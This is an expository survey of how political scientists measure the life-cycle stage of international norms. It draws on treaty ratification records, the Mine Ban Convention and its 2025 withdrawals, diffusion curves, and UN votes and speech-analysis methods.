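# Measuring which life-cycle stage an international norm has reached

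## The norm life cycle and why a norm's stage must be inferred

An international norm is a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. In world politics those actors are mostly states, and examples of norms are that governments do not torture prisoners and that armies spare the other side's medics. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) sets out the best-known account of how norms arise and spread, the norm life cycle. It has three stages, in which a norm emerges, then spreads quickly from state to state, and finally becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone discusses it.

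Researchers cannot observe a norm's stage directly, so they must infer it from what governments sign, say, legislate and do, and from what happens when a government breaks the norm.

### What counts as a norm

The definition above is Finnemore and Sikkink's. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm*, breaks it into three components: a sense that something ought to happen ("oughtness"), a particular actor who ought to act, and a particular action. Members of some society must share all three, and the norm must be specific enough for them to identify a violator.

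A norm stripped of its "ought" is only a regularity of behavior. American adults drink coffee in the morning, for example, but nobody shames the ones who don't. If the "ought" is there but no actor is specified, the statement is a moral principle, such as "elections ought to be regulated". "Good governments ought to regulate elections to keep them free and fair" is a norm, because a government can fail to do this and other people can point out the failure. Jurkovich uses this distinction to answer a question from earlier research, which was why the "sustainable development norm" did not change state behavior as the life cycle model would predict. Nearly everyone agrees that sustainable development is good, but there is no shared view of who must do what, so on Jurkovich's account there was never a norm to measure.

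A norm exists only as far as people share it, unlike a law, which can exist when hardly anyone knows of it or believes in it. By January 2017, 165 states had ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which includes a right to food. Yet other states did not shame the United Kingdom at UN meetings over the four million or more Britons who lacked secure access to food in 2012. Governments that deliberately starve people do get shamed, which suggests that the norm states share is much narrower than the law they ratified.

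Jurkovich also distinguishes norms from acts that are good but optional, which philosophers call supererogatory. In April 2017, for example, forty-one donors, most of them states, pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. The pledges were praiseworthy, but donors often fail to pay what they pledge, and Jurkovich doubts that they face consequences for it.

### The three stages

In the emergence stage, the main actors are norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about proper behavior who set out to persuade states. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He went on to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to promote the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute such people's motives to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. Entrepreneurs need an organization to work from, either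 one built for the purpose or a standing body such as the UN. They also always have to contend with existing norms, as Dunant and his colleagues did when they had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical personnel as spoils of war. Wording can matter a great deal. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

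Emergence ends at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted it, and that some states count for more than others. A state is critical if the norm's practical goal can't be achieved without it, or if its moral standing influences other states. They also admit that no theory explains why norms tip or gives criteria for predicting when one will. Before a norm tips, states must usually build it into international rules or organizations, though women's suffrage spread without that.

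In the cascade that follows the tipping point, states that have already adopted the norm, international organizations and campaign networks press the remaining states to adopt it too. They socialize these holdouts through diplomatic praise and censure, backed by material rewards and sanctions. The holdouts adopt the norm because they want to belong, because their leaders want others to think well of them, and because a government's reputation abroad affects its legitimacy at home. One observable change is that states begin to adopt the norm without any domestic movement demanding it. So to place a norm before or after its tipping point, a researcher needs to know how many states have adopted it and why the latest ones did.

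Internalization comes at the far end of the cascade, when actors take the norm for granted. They conform almost automatically, so it makes little sense to ask about their motives. Few people today, for example, debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Professional training brings such norms into bureaucracies by teaching lawyers, soldiers and economists what their profession values, and repetition turns conformity into habit.

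Many norms never get that far, or even to the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of temperance. Many campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also ran a powerful campaign against drink, but it never reached a critical mass. Jurkovich suspects that most attempts to create norms may fail, and uses the word "norm" only once a community shares the expectation, so a standard in the emergence stage is only a candidate. This difference in usage matters little as long as the analyst says *among whom* the norm is supposed to hold, because a few dozen governments may fully share a standard that is still only a proposal to everybody else.

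### Why the evidence is indirect

A norm consists of shared judgments, which researchers cannot observe directly. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the same is true of interests and threats, which political scientists routinely infer. Norms are easier to study in one respect, because people acting under a shared "ought" tend to explain themselves and to praise and blame each other, and researchers can collect what they say. When the United States kept land mines in South Korea, for example, it gave reasons. Finnemore and Sikkink take those reasons as evidence that Washington recognized the emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had no need to explain itself.

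Jurkovich is stricter about what such talk can prove. People also praise optional good deeds and justify them with phrases like "it was the right thing to do", so a researcher who counts praise and justifications will mistake some optional deeds for norms. Jurkovich treats the response to violation as both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm, and verbal justification as neither. This objection applies less to the Korean example, because the United States was excusing a failure to comply, and nobody needs an excuse for skipping an optional good deed. Requiring a response to violation also looks too strict for the most successful norms, because there is no reaction to record if nobody breaks the rule.

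Evidence of a norm becomes scarcer as the norm succeeds. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that internalized norms are hard to discern, and offer *International Organization*, the journal that published their paper, as a possible case. In its first fifty years the journal published one article on gender or women. They suggest that scholars took it so much for granted that gender was not a topic for international relations that it did not occur to them to submit anything on it. But the publication record would look the same if these scholars had preferred other journals, or if the editors had rejected their work. There is also little debate about a standard that nobody has yet proposed. A researcher who finds little debate therefore needs other evidence, such as the history of earlier arguments, to tell whether a norm is at the beginning or the end of its life cycle.

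### Keeping the norm apart from the behavior

Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behavior it is meant to explain. Suppose a researcher notices that few states use a certain weapon, concludes that there is a norm against it, and then cites the norm to explain why few states use it. This explanation only repeats the observation, and it could never be proved wrong, because any fall in use would count as evidence of the norm and any rise as evidence of its absence. The real reason might be that the weapon is expensive or useless, or that most states never had it.

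To test whether a norm affects behavior, researchers need to use statements and reactions to establish what states regard as appropriate, and then look separately at what states do. The two often differ. More than 120 countries had ratified the UN Convention against Torture by 2000, but Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) note in *Breaking the Ban* that many states went on torturing.

In *Norms*, Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) describe a widely used scheme with four indicators of how robust a norm is: acceptance in treaties and discourse, third parties' reactions to violations, implementation in institutions, and compliance. Including compliance is reasonable if the aim is to describe the norm's condition, but it makes the reasoning circular if the score is then used to explain why states comply.

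### Stage, strength and one state's acceptance

Arguments about whether a norm is "holding" often confuse three things. A norm's *stage* is how far it has spread across the whole system of states and by what process it is still spreading. Its *strength* (many authors say "robustness", meaning nearly the same thing) is how far actors collectively expect states to follow it. *One state's acceptance* of the norm can collapse while the norm's stage and strength barely change.

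The norm against torture is the best worked example. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration produced legal memos that redefined torture and argued that the president could authorize it. The CIA ran a secret detention program that held at least 119 people, with the cooperation of some forty foreign governments. American support for the norm also weakened. Jurkovich cites a 2016 poll in which 63 percent of Americans said torture was "often" or "sometimes" justified. Anyone who looked only at the United States would have concluded that the norm was dying.

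Schmidt and Sikkink looked at states other than the United States. None withdrew from any of the three main torture treaties, and membership of the UN convention rose to 162 by 2017. Before 2000, states had made few formal objections to reservations that undercut the convention, but twenty-six countries made them afterwards. However, ten of the forty-odd new members refused to recognize the committee that monitors the convention, and the states that had helped the CIA program appear to have abused human rights more afterwards. The damage was mostly local, since global human rights trends did not shift.

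A norm's stage may also not match its strength. By 2000 the norm against torture had spread through most of the world, but Schmidt and Sikkink rate it only "somewhat robust" at that date because so many of the governments that had signed up to it were torturing people.

Much of the available data is most directly about whether individual states accept a norm. For example, Girard (2020), *Reconciling the Theoretical and Empirical Study of International Norms*, treats a country's adoption of the norm of equality for lesbian, gay and bisexual people as something that cannot be observed directly, and estimates it from 13 laws and policies in 196 countries. A further inference is needed to get from these country-level estimates to the norm's stage in the international system. Scholars also mean different things by a norm's strength. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International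 Relations* (2025), assessments of strength vary widely with the underlying concept and have often led to competing conclusions.

### Moving backward

The original model barely covers decline. Finnemore and Sikkink note that an established norm can become the standard that newer norms compete against, but their sequence has no stage after internalization. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), a post on a scholars' blog, criticized this omission and drew attention to Ryder McKeown's proposal to add "norm regress", illustrated by American revisionism on torture. Given what Schmidt and Sikkink found, that case shows regress more clearly in one powerful state and some of its partners than in the system as a whole.

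García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, adds regression as a fourth stage, which a norm may enter because it becomes obsolete, changes, or is replaced by another norm. She also argues that actors continue to contest norms they have internalized. If so, a new dispute over an old norm is weak evidence that the norm is regressing. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, trace the original model's lack of a regression stage to its design, which includes entrepreneurs only at the start, gives domestic politics a shrinking role, and presumes that the finished norm is stable. The model therefore leaves out "antipreneurs", who defend the status quo against a new norm, and saboteurs, who undermine an existing one.

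Scholars dispute how often norms disappear. Dal Mastio and Panizza summarize a study of six security cases in which the outcome of erosion depended on how strong the challengers were relative to the defenders, how deeply institutions had embedded the norm, and how precise it was. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject claims of norm death as empirically incorrect. But norms can weaken without dying, so if half the world's states support a norm at a given date, that figure alone doesn't show whether support is rising or falling.

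### The five main indicators

Researchers mostly use five kinds of evidence. Treaty ratifications and counts of adopting states show how many governments have formally accepted the norm, and when. Votes, resolutions and official speeches show what governments will endorse in public. Domestic statutes, agencies and procedures show whether a government has incorporated the norm at home. Compliance rates show how often states do what the norm requires. Finally, researchers look at how states justify violations and whether others object, punish the violator or let the violation pass.

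## Treaty ratification and counts of adopting states

Researchers usually begin measuring how far a norm has spread by counting the states that have joined a treaty on it. The records are public, cover nearly every state and give exact dates. But a government can take several kinds of action on a treaty, and researchers often group them all as "adoption".

### What a treaty record contains

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, also known as the Ottawa Treaty, prohibits antipersonnel land mines. Its records include examples of almost every action a state can take on a treaty.

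A government that *signs* a treaty declares that it supports the text and intends to join. In the meantime it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it accepts the obligations only when it *ratifies*, which in most countries takes a vote in parliament. Ratification can come decades after signing. According to Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, the Marshall Islands signed in December 1997 and ratified in March 2025. A state that missed the signing period can *accede*, which has the same effect as ratifying. A newly independent state can *succeed* to a treaty that its parent state had joined. Montenegro did this in 2006 and South Sudan in 2011, so the number of parties rose each time because a country had split.

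A *reservation* is a statement in which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. The Mine Ban Convention permits none, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) notes. But seven parties declared, in similar words, that their soldiers could take part in operations alongside the forces of non-members that use mines. Australia added that its forces would not be "using" mines if they only benefited indirectly or incidentally from mines laid by others. Chile, by contrast, promised to apply the core ban provisionally before the convention bound it. The Dutch database labels all of these declarations "reservation", so a researcher who relied on the label would count Chile's promise as a weaker commitment. Ignoring declarations altogether would make Australia's membership look identical to that of Austria, which attached none.

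A treaty *enters into force* once enough states have ratified it. The Mine Ban Convention needed 40 ratifications. It received the fortieth on September 16, 1998, and took effect on March 1, 1999. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in a footnote that entry into force may be a useful proxy for the critical mass a norm needs. But negotiators set the requirement, and it varies between treaties. The nuclear ban treaty required 50 ratifications, while the nuclear test ban can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The date of entry into force therefore depends on the negotiators' choice as well as on the norm's spread.

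Finally, a party can *withdraw*. To leave the Mine Ban Convention, it must explain its reasons and give six months' notice. If it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. None of these acts shows whether a government complies with the treaty.

### The two cases behind the one-third figure

Finnemore and Sikkink claim that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them, and they support this claim with two cases, women's suffrage and land mines.

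The suffrage figures come from a 1997 quantitative analysis by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan of when countries gave women the vote. As Finnemore and Sikkink report it, twenty states had done so by 1930, about a third of those then existing, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Counting from 1890, the rate rose from one new adopter every two years to more than two a year. The analysis also showed that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, whereas afterwards countries did so without such pressure. This change in domestic pressure is better evidence of a tipping point than the faster rate, since a norm can gain adopters faster without any change in how it spreads.

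For land mines, Finnemore and Sikkink count 60 states supporting a ban by May 1997, again about a third of the total. They write that a cascade followed and that 124 states ratified the treaty in December 1997. Treaty records contradict the ratification claim. The Ottawa conference that December was for signing the treaty, and Verdragenbank lists 123 signatures for the month but only three ratifications, by Canada, Ireland and Mauritius. Belize became the 124th signatory in late February 1998, and the convention did not have 124 parties until 2002.

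The mistake does not invalidate the case, since going from 60 supporters to 123 signatories in seven months is still very fast. But it hides how much the result depends on what counts as adopting. If adopting means publicly supporting a ban, the norm passed one-third of states around May 1997. If it means signing, the norm passed that point on December 3, 1997, when about eighty states signed. If it means ratifying, the norm passed it in early 1999. Measured by ratification, the norm also spread fastest before it reached a third of states. By the dates in the Dutch database, roughly 55 states ratified or acceded in 1998, 30 in 1999 and 20 in 2000. Most of these governments had probably decided by the end of 1997, so the later dates mainly show how long their parliaments took.

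The date of the signing conference also shaped the count. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted fifty states and twenty-four observers in Ottawa and, as Global Rift recounts, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Any government that wanted to be there had to decide by then, so some of the rush that looks like a cascade was due to the deadline.

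Both cases are also successes. To test whether one-third matters, a researcher would need to include norms that stalled after reaching a third of states and norms that never got that far. No one predicted the threshold in either case. Ramirez and colleagues identified 1930 by looking back over the whole series, but anyone following a campaign in progress has only the data up to that point.

### A third of what?

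A norm now needs 65 adopters to reach one-third of the United Nations' 193 members. In 1950 the UN had only 60 members. By 1970 it had 127, and 65 would have been about half. If no new state adopts a norm, decolonization can push its share of adopters back below a third even though no state has abandoned it.

New states can also inflate the share. Israel, for example, had women voting from its first election in 1949, so it joined the total number of states and the list of adopters at almost the same time. Such a case is hard to classify because the share is the same whether the founders copied what modern states do, which would be the kind of socialization the life cycle model describes, or supported women's suffrage long before they had a state.

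The share of states that have joined a treaty also depends on which states are counted. The Holy See, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine are parties to the Mine Ban Convention but not members of the UN, so dividing the number of parties by the UN's 193 members slightly overstates the share. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), which summarizes the ban campaign's yearly report, avoids this by counting 197 states, 166 of which were then parties.

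### One-third on a smooth curve

Even a perfect count may show no break at one-third. Let *p* be the share of states that have adopted a norm, and suppose it follows the logistic curve, the standard S-shaped model of things that spread by contact. The speed of adoption at any moment is

*dp/dt* = *kp*(1 − *p*),

where *k* is the growth rate. Adoption is slow at the start because there are few adopters to imitate, and slow at the end because few states are left to persuade. It is fastest when half the states have adopted, at which point the speed is *k*/4. At one-third it is 2*k*/9, already 89 percent of the maximum.

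On a logistic curve, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) grows by *k* every year. It rises from −ln 2 when *p* is one-third to zero when *p* is one-half, so the norm reaches one-third of states (ln 2)/*k*, or about 0.69/*k*, years before the midpoint. With 193 states and *k* = 0.2 per year, that gap is about three and a half years. Between eight and nine states a year would be adopting the norm at the one-third mark, and between nine and ten at the midpoint, when adoption is fastest. The climb from 10 to 90 percent would take about 22 years.

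Nothing special happens on this curve at one-third, because the same rule governs every adopter from first to last. The curve bends upward most sharply where *p* is about 21 percent, so a researcher looking for the moment when adoption "took off" would find one even though the data contain no threshold. To establish a real tipping point, a researcher would have to show that the rule itself changed, either because *k* jumped or because something once necessary for adoption, such as a domestic movement, no longer was. Ramirez and colleagues offer evidence of the second kind of change for suffrage, but the land mine figures contain no comparable evidence.

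### Curves without imitation

Adoptions can follow an S-shaped curve even if states do not influence each other. Suppose a war independently convinces many governments that they should change a law. Some change it within a year, most take four or five, and a few take ten. The running total will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as it would if the norm had spread by imitation.

Something like this may have contributed to the suffrage figures. The twenty years after 1930 include the Second World War and the constitution-writing that followed it. French women gained the vote in 1944, and Italian and Japanese women in 1945, when Japan was under American occupation. Occupation and a new constitution could also explain why domestic pressure became less necessary, so the change Ramirez and colleagues found fits imitation between states well but does not prove it. A researcher would want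 to know whether countries untouched by the war sped up too. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the norm spread in similar ways in Latin America, which saw little of the fighting, and this favors their reading.

Exact dates sometimes help show why states joined a treaty. Greece signed the Mine Ban Convention in 1997 and announced that it would ratify once the conditions were right. It ratified on September 25, 2003, and Verdragenbank gives the same date for the accession of Türkiye, its neighbor and rival. The shared date suggests a bargain much more than imitation. Armenia, which has not joined, told the signing conference that it supported the convention but would take part fully only if others in its region made a similar commitment, according to a table of non-members' positions in a United Nations document (2025). Governments like these may be convinced of a norm long before they join because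 they are waiting for their neighbors, or they may join because their neighbors do, without being especially convinced.

Campaigners can also produce a cascade deliberately. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) examines how the bans on land mines and on cluster munitions (a 2008 treaty) got started. In Petrova's account, campaign groups and a few leading states "engineered" both cascades, which began earlier than existing theory would predict. Early adopters wanted to be seen as leaders rather than to imitate their peers, and campaigners relied more on praising them than on shaming the laggards. Petrova also argues that opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped these norms take off. Her reasoning about leadership suggests that this happened because smaller states have more chance to lead when the great powers decline to.

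In the original model, the wish for esteem belongs mainly to the second stage, after the tipping point. If Petrova is right, it was already at work among the first few dozen supporters of the mine ban, and motives did not shift when the count passed sixty. Her argument also gives a reason to discount early counts, because Axworthy and his allies deliberately left the UN's disarmament talks, where any state could block agreement, and built a coalition of willing states. Support from fifty states in such a coalition is weaker evidence about the remaining 140 or so than support from fifty states across the range of opinion would be. Still, campaigners cannot engineer every outcome, and more than seventy further states did sign.

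### Critical states and the nuclear ban treaty

Besides a sufficient number of states, a cascade needs the support of some critical ones. In the land mine case, Finnemore and Sikkink point to France and Britain, which both produced mines and came out in favor of the treaty in mid-1997. They also point to South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose decision carried moral weight with other African states and beyond. A state that neither made nor used mines would not have been critical. They do not think every critical state has to join, since the norm cascaded even though the United States refused.

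The idea of critical states is sensible but easy to abuse. An analyst can always find an influential state among the early adopters of a norm that spread, or among the holdouts from one that stalled, and call it critical. Listing the critical states before counting adopters guards against this. That is easier for states whose cooperation the norm physically requires, such as the owners of a weapon, than for states with moral stature, whose influence usually shows only afterwards.

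The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a good test because the states that matter most are obviously the nine with nuclear weapons. None of them took part in negotiating the treaty in 2017, and none has joined it since. The treaty gained its fiftieth ratification in October 2020 and had 65 parties by late June 2022, almost exactly a third of the states that could join. By the end of September 2025 it had 74, or about 38 percent. Reaching one-third was followed by a slowdown rather than a cascade, with fifteen new parties in the twenty months before and nine in the thirty-nine months after.

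This is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's claim, which was only that norms rarely tip *before* a third of states adopt them. But it shows that one-third is at best a minimum, and that a campaign may be no closer to tipping after passing it than before. The obvious explanation is that the nuclear powers have not joined, though the campaign may also have been running out of willing states.

Joining required little of most of the 74 parties, which had no nuclear weapons and had already promised in an earlier treaty not to acquire any. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, is also a party, but any moral influence this history gave it did not persuade any of the nine nuclear-armed states to join. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports that the nuclear-armed states were still resisting disarmament commitments and were spending more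 on their arsenals. The states that have joined may be entirely sincere in supporting the norm against possessing nuclear weapons, but as a measure of support across the international system, the count of parties mostly reflects the opinion of states that the ban does not require to give anything up.

The mine ban began in a better position because France, Britain and other producers joined. But Russia, China and the United States did not, and Russia's absence proved very important.

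### The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Convention

The convention only gained members in its first quarter-century. When the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Ichikawa (2025), the convention's president, said in *Statement by the 22MSP President* that no party had decided to withdraw before. Finland and Poland soon gave notice too.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
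|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

Five states gave notice of withdrawal within eight weeks. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus and were reacting to the same war, so they would probably have moved at about the same time even without influencing each other. The timing is therefore weak evidence of contagion. The Baltic states and Poland also coordinated, and Estonia (2025) told the other parties that their defense ministers had jointly recommended withdrawal on March 18, 2025. But the war alone was not enough to cause withdrawal, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the convention.

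The convention requires a withdrawing state to explain its decision, so the UN has published each government's reasons. Estonia describes its withdrawal as "a limited and proportionate response" to the Russian threat and acknowledges that the convention's humanitarian aims remain relevant (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Lithuania also reaffirms those aims, but states that mines are "important tools for conventional warfare" and would wear down enemy soldiers psychologically (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Latvia argues that no alternative could replace what mines add to its defenses (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Finland's explanation is the shortest, a single paragraph about the security situation and the need to have mines available again that does not mention humanitarian aims (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Poland had already told the other parties in June that "effective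 disarmament cannot be one-sided" (Poland, 2025).

Each of these withdrawals lowered the count by one, but the governments did not all reject the norm to the same degree. Estonia says it still believes in the norm but was forced to make an exception. Lithuania's disagreement is more basic. It disputes the campaigners' claim that mines have little military use, so it has less reason to rejoin the treaty when the danger passes. Poland objects to the lack of reciprocity, since a ban that Russia ignores does not protect Poles from Russian mines. This is the critical-state problem from a member state's point of view.

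Ukraine does not fit any column of the record. The convention did not let it withdraw while it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other parties rejected this at their meeting that December, affirming that the convention does not allow suspension. They still count Ukraine as a member, although its government does not consider itself bound for now.

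While five states were leaving the treaty, others were joining. The Marshall Islands ratified in March 2025, Tonga acceded two days before the Baltic notices, and Lebanon acceded in May 2026. The total fell only slightly, from a peak of 166 (84 percent of the world's states) to 162 (82 percent) in December 2026. The loss is heavier when judged by which states left and which joined. Under Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the critical states for this norm are those that make or use mines, and Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing them. He also describes the five exits as the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

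No one knows how many departures would show that a norm is in retreat. Scholars have not proposed a threshold for decline to match the one-third threshold for takeoff, and there is no reason to assume that the two would be the same. The mine ban still has 162 parties, far more than one-third of states. Whether the next state to leave has a hostile neighbor would be more informative than the number of departures, because the shared shock of Russia's war could not easily explain the departure of a state without one.

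Some of the largest changes in how states treat a norm do not affect the number of parties. The United States never joined the convention, but for years it largely behaved as though the norm applied to it. Abramson notes that it used banned mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth rescinded the restrictive policy then in force and allowed American forces to deploy mines anywhere in the world. Because the United States was not a party, the count reflected neither its earlier restraint nor this reversal.

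## Votes, resolutions and official speeches

Votes and speeches can fill some of the gaps in treaty records. Nearly every government votes and speaks at the United Nations each year, whatever treaties it belongs to, so researchers can follow its position between its rare treaty signatures and ratifications. They use votes, speeches and treaties together to measure a norm's *concordance*, the degree to which states express agreement with it.

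### Votes, sponsors and amendments

In a recorded vote of the General Assembly, each of the 193 members can vote yes or no, abstain, or stay away. In October 2026 the Assembly adopted a declaration on preparing for pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). The other 35 members did not vote. Some may have been avoiding a choice, while others may have had no diplomat free or have lost their vote over unpaid dues. A researcher who counts absences as abstentions would report 37 uncommitted states instead of two.

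A vote covers the whole text, which may contain much besides the norm in question. In November 2026 the United States forced a vote on the drugs resolution that the Assembly passes every two years. Phillips (2026), in *The 2026 drugs ‘omnibus’ resolution*, explains that the United States objected to passages on gender mainstreaming and on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. States had already agreed to this language in earlier texts. Coding the American objection as a position on drug control would be a mistake.

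Votes on amendments are more precise because they isolate the disputed words. An amendment can weaken a text by deleting a passage, replacing "demands" with "encourages", or adding "in accordance with national law". According to Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026), the United States tried that autumn to weaken drafts that mentioned women's rights, sexual orientation and the International Criminal Court. States that vote against such changes are defending particular words, which is better evidence of support than voting for the finished text.

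Amendments can also change what the final vote means. Global Issues' *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025) recounts that the United States proposed an Assembly resolution on Ukraine in early 2025, but abstained on it after European amendments altered it so much. The Security Council passed the original wording the same day, while the European sponsors of the amendments abstained. From the final Assembly tally alone, the United States would appear indifferent to a text it had written.

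Co-sponsorship helps to separate enthusiasts from states that go along. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly backed a World Court ruling on climate change by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) names Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, as the main drafter, working with several other countries. Vanuatu's yes vote counts the same as one from a government that took no part until the vote, but the list of sponsors distinguishes the two.

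The United Nations General Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote. Its president asks whether members agree to adopt the text, hears no objection and declares it adopted. In a transcript from July 2026, this takes three sentences, and delegations then have five minutes each to explain their positions. Governments can use these explanations to say that they accept the text but read a paragraph narrowly, or that they disagree with part of it. The explanations may be the only public record of dissent from a text adopted this way.

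### What each method would record

Speeches contain more detail than votes, but researchers have to convert them into countable data. *Quantitative Text Analysis in International Relations* (2026), a review of the field, covers word lists, topic models, trained classifiers and large language models. Researchers still code speeches by hand as well.

Sudan's February 2014 statement to the Security Council on the responsibility to protect shows how the methods differ. Under this principle, states must protect their populations from mass atrocities, and other states should step in if they fail. In a 2015 study of such statements, Powers quotes Sudan as wishing to endorse the principle but adding that it was "open to very different interpretations" and contradicted both national sovereignty and "States' primary responsibility for the protection of their civilians".

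*Word counts* are the simplest method. The researcher lists phrases that indicate the norm, and a program finds them. *R2P in the UN Security Council* (Gifkins 2016) uses such a list for the Council's resolutions, including both "responsibility to protect" and "responsibility for the protection". This list would count two references to the norm in Sudan's speech, but Sudan used the second phrase for something it said the norm contradicts.

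Sentiment analysis adds a score for the tone of the surrounding words. "Endorse" and "respect" would raise Sudan's score and "contradiction" would lower it, so the result might be mildly positive.

*Topic models* do not need a list of phrases. An algorithm finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same speeches, the researcher names each group, and the program estimates how much of each speech belongs to each topic. It might score Sudan's statement as 60 percent "protection of civilians" and 40 percent "sovereignty". A French speech demanding intervention in Sudan could get the same scores, because the model measures what a speech is about, not which side the speaker takes. Researchers also need to check the topics against what experts know of the subject. *Discursive Landscapes and Unsupervised Topic Modeling in IR* (2018) aims to do this for Security Council speeches on Afghanistan.

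*Trained classifiers* can identify which side a speech takes. People label a sample of speeches as, say, supporting or opposing the norm, and a program learns which wording goes with each label and then labels the rest. If the sample contained few endorsements qualified by a "but", the program would probably label Sudan as supporting the norm.

Large language models can classify speeches without a labeled sample. In *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*, Peez and Scherzinger (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label 6,044 speeches as supportive of UN sanctions, neutral or opposed. They asked it for the speaker's stance rather than sentiment, since a diplomat can support sanctions in a grim tone or reject them politely. For Sudan, a model with those three options would have to choose one, and "neutral" would hide that the speaker said both yes and no.

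In *hand coding*, a person following written instructions could record both that Sudan endorsed the principle by name and that it disputed what the principle means. The method is laborious and depends on the coder's judgment. Peez and Scherzinger considered their 6,044 speeches too many to code reliably by hand.

### The main collections

The General Debate, one of the two bodies of speeches used most in this research, opens the UN General Assembly's session each September. Nearly every state sends a leader or minister to speak. *Mining United Nations General Assembly Debates* (2024) assembles these speeches from 1946 to 2023. Because speakers choose their own subjects and have limited time, the speeches are good evidence of their governments' priorities.

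The Security Council has only fifteen members and mostly discusses crises. *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025) collects every available public transcript from 1946 to 2024, with over 100,000 speeches and 87 million words. These transcripts are better evidence of how governments argue about particular cases, but they omit states that are neither members nor invited speakers.

Raw counts of a phrase in Council speeches can rise simply because there are more speeches. Schoenfeld, Eckhard and colleagues (2019) built an earlier collection, *The UN Security Council debates 1995-2017*, by converting the UN's PDF files to text and splitting them wherever a line began with a form of address such as "Mr." and a name. This produced 65,393 speeches, 1,374 of them with no country or organization listed. The number of speeches grew from about 1,400 a year in the late 1990s to 5,400 in 2017, largely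 because the Council held more open debates with outside speakers. A phrase used in a constant 5 percent of speeches would have gone from about 70 speeches a year to 270, which a researcher could mistake for a norm cascade. Percentages avoid that mistake, although they can still shift when a different set of countries is speaking.

Schoenfeld and colleagues also identify a common type of meeting with only one speech, in which the Council's president calls a vote on a resolution that members negotiated in private. The transcript doesn't include the bargaining over the wording, which might be the best evidence of what each state accepts.

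### What governments say about themselves

*Dynamics of salient normative status dimensions and issues* (Hecht, 2025) distinguishes between talking about a value and claiming to live by it. Hecht read all 3,142 General Debate speeches from seventeen years between 1978 and 2023 and recorded whether each speaker presented their own country's domestic record, policies or goals as positive in any of six areas: democracy, human rights, gender equality, the environment, economic development, and social development or fighting poverty. Praise for other countries and calls for UN action didn't count. Costa Rica's 2012 statement that it generated 90 percent of its energy from renewable sources counted under the environment.

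Hecht then used an automated keyword search to measure *issue salience*, meaning how many speakers raised the subject at all. For gender equality, the keywords were "gender", "women", "woman", "female" and "girl". Both measures give the percentage of speakers with at least one mention. This makes years easier to compare, because speeches became shorter after 2001, when the Assembly introduced a voluntary limit of fifteen minutes, and the number of speakers rose from 140 in 1978 to 195 in 2018.

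In 1982, about 36 percent of speakers highlighted their economic development and about 26 percent their efforts against poverty. Four speakers mentioned protecting the environment at home, and one mentioned gender equality. By 1994, democracy and economic development were the two most common claims. References to democracy and human rights at home declined in the 2000s before leveling off. The share of speakers highlighting social development rose to over 70 percent, with peaks in 2016 and 2021, and by 2019 both the environment and gender equality came up more often than democracy. Hecht describes this as an expansion, since governments added new claims without dropping the old ones.

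The two measures often moved separately. Many speakers mentioned women around the UN's 1995 conference on women in Beijing, but few said anything about equality in their own countries until after the UN created UN Women, its agency for gender equality, in 2010. Claims about domestic environmental action rose after the Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, and more steeply after the Paris Agreement of 2015. Hecht concludes that building a value into institutions encourages governments to identify with it, though the timing alone can't rule out a common cause, such as stronger campaigning.

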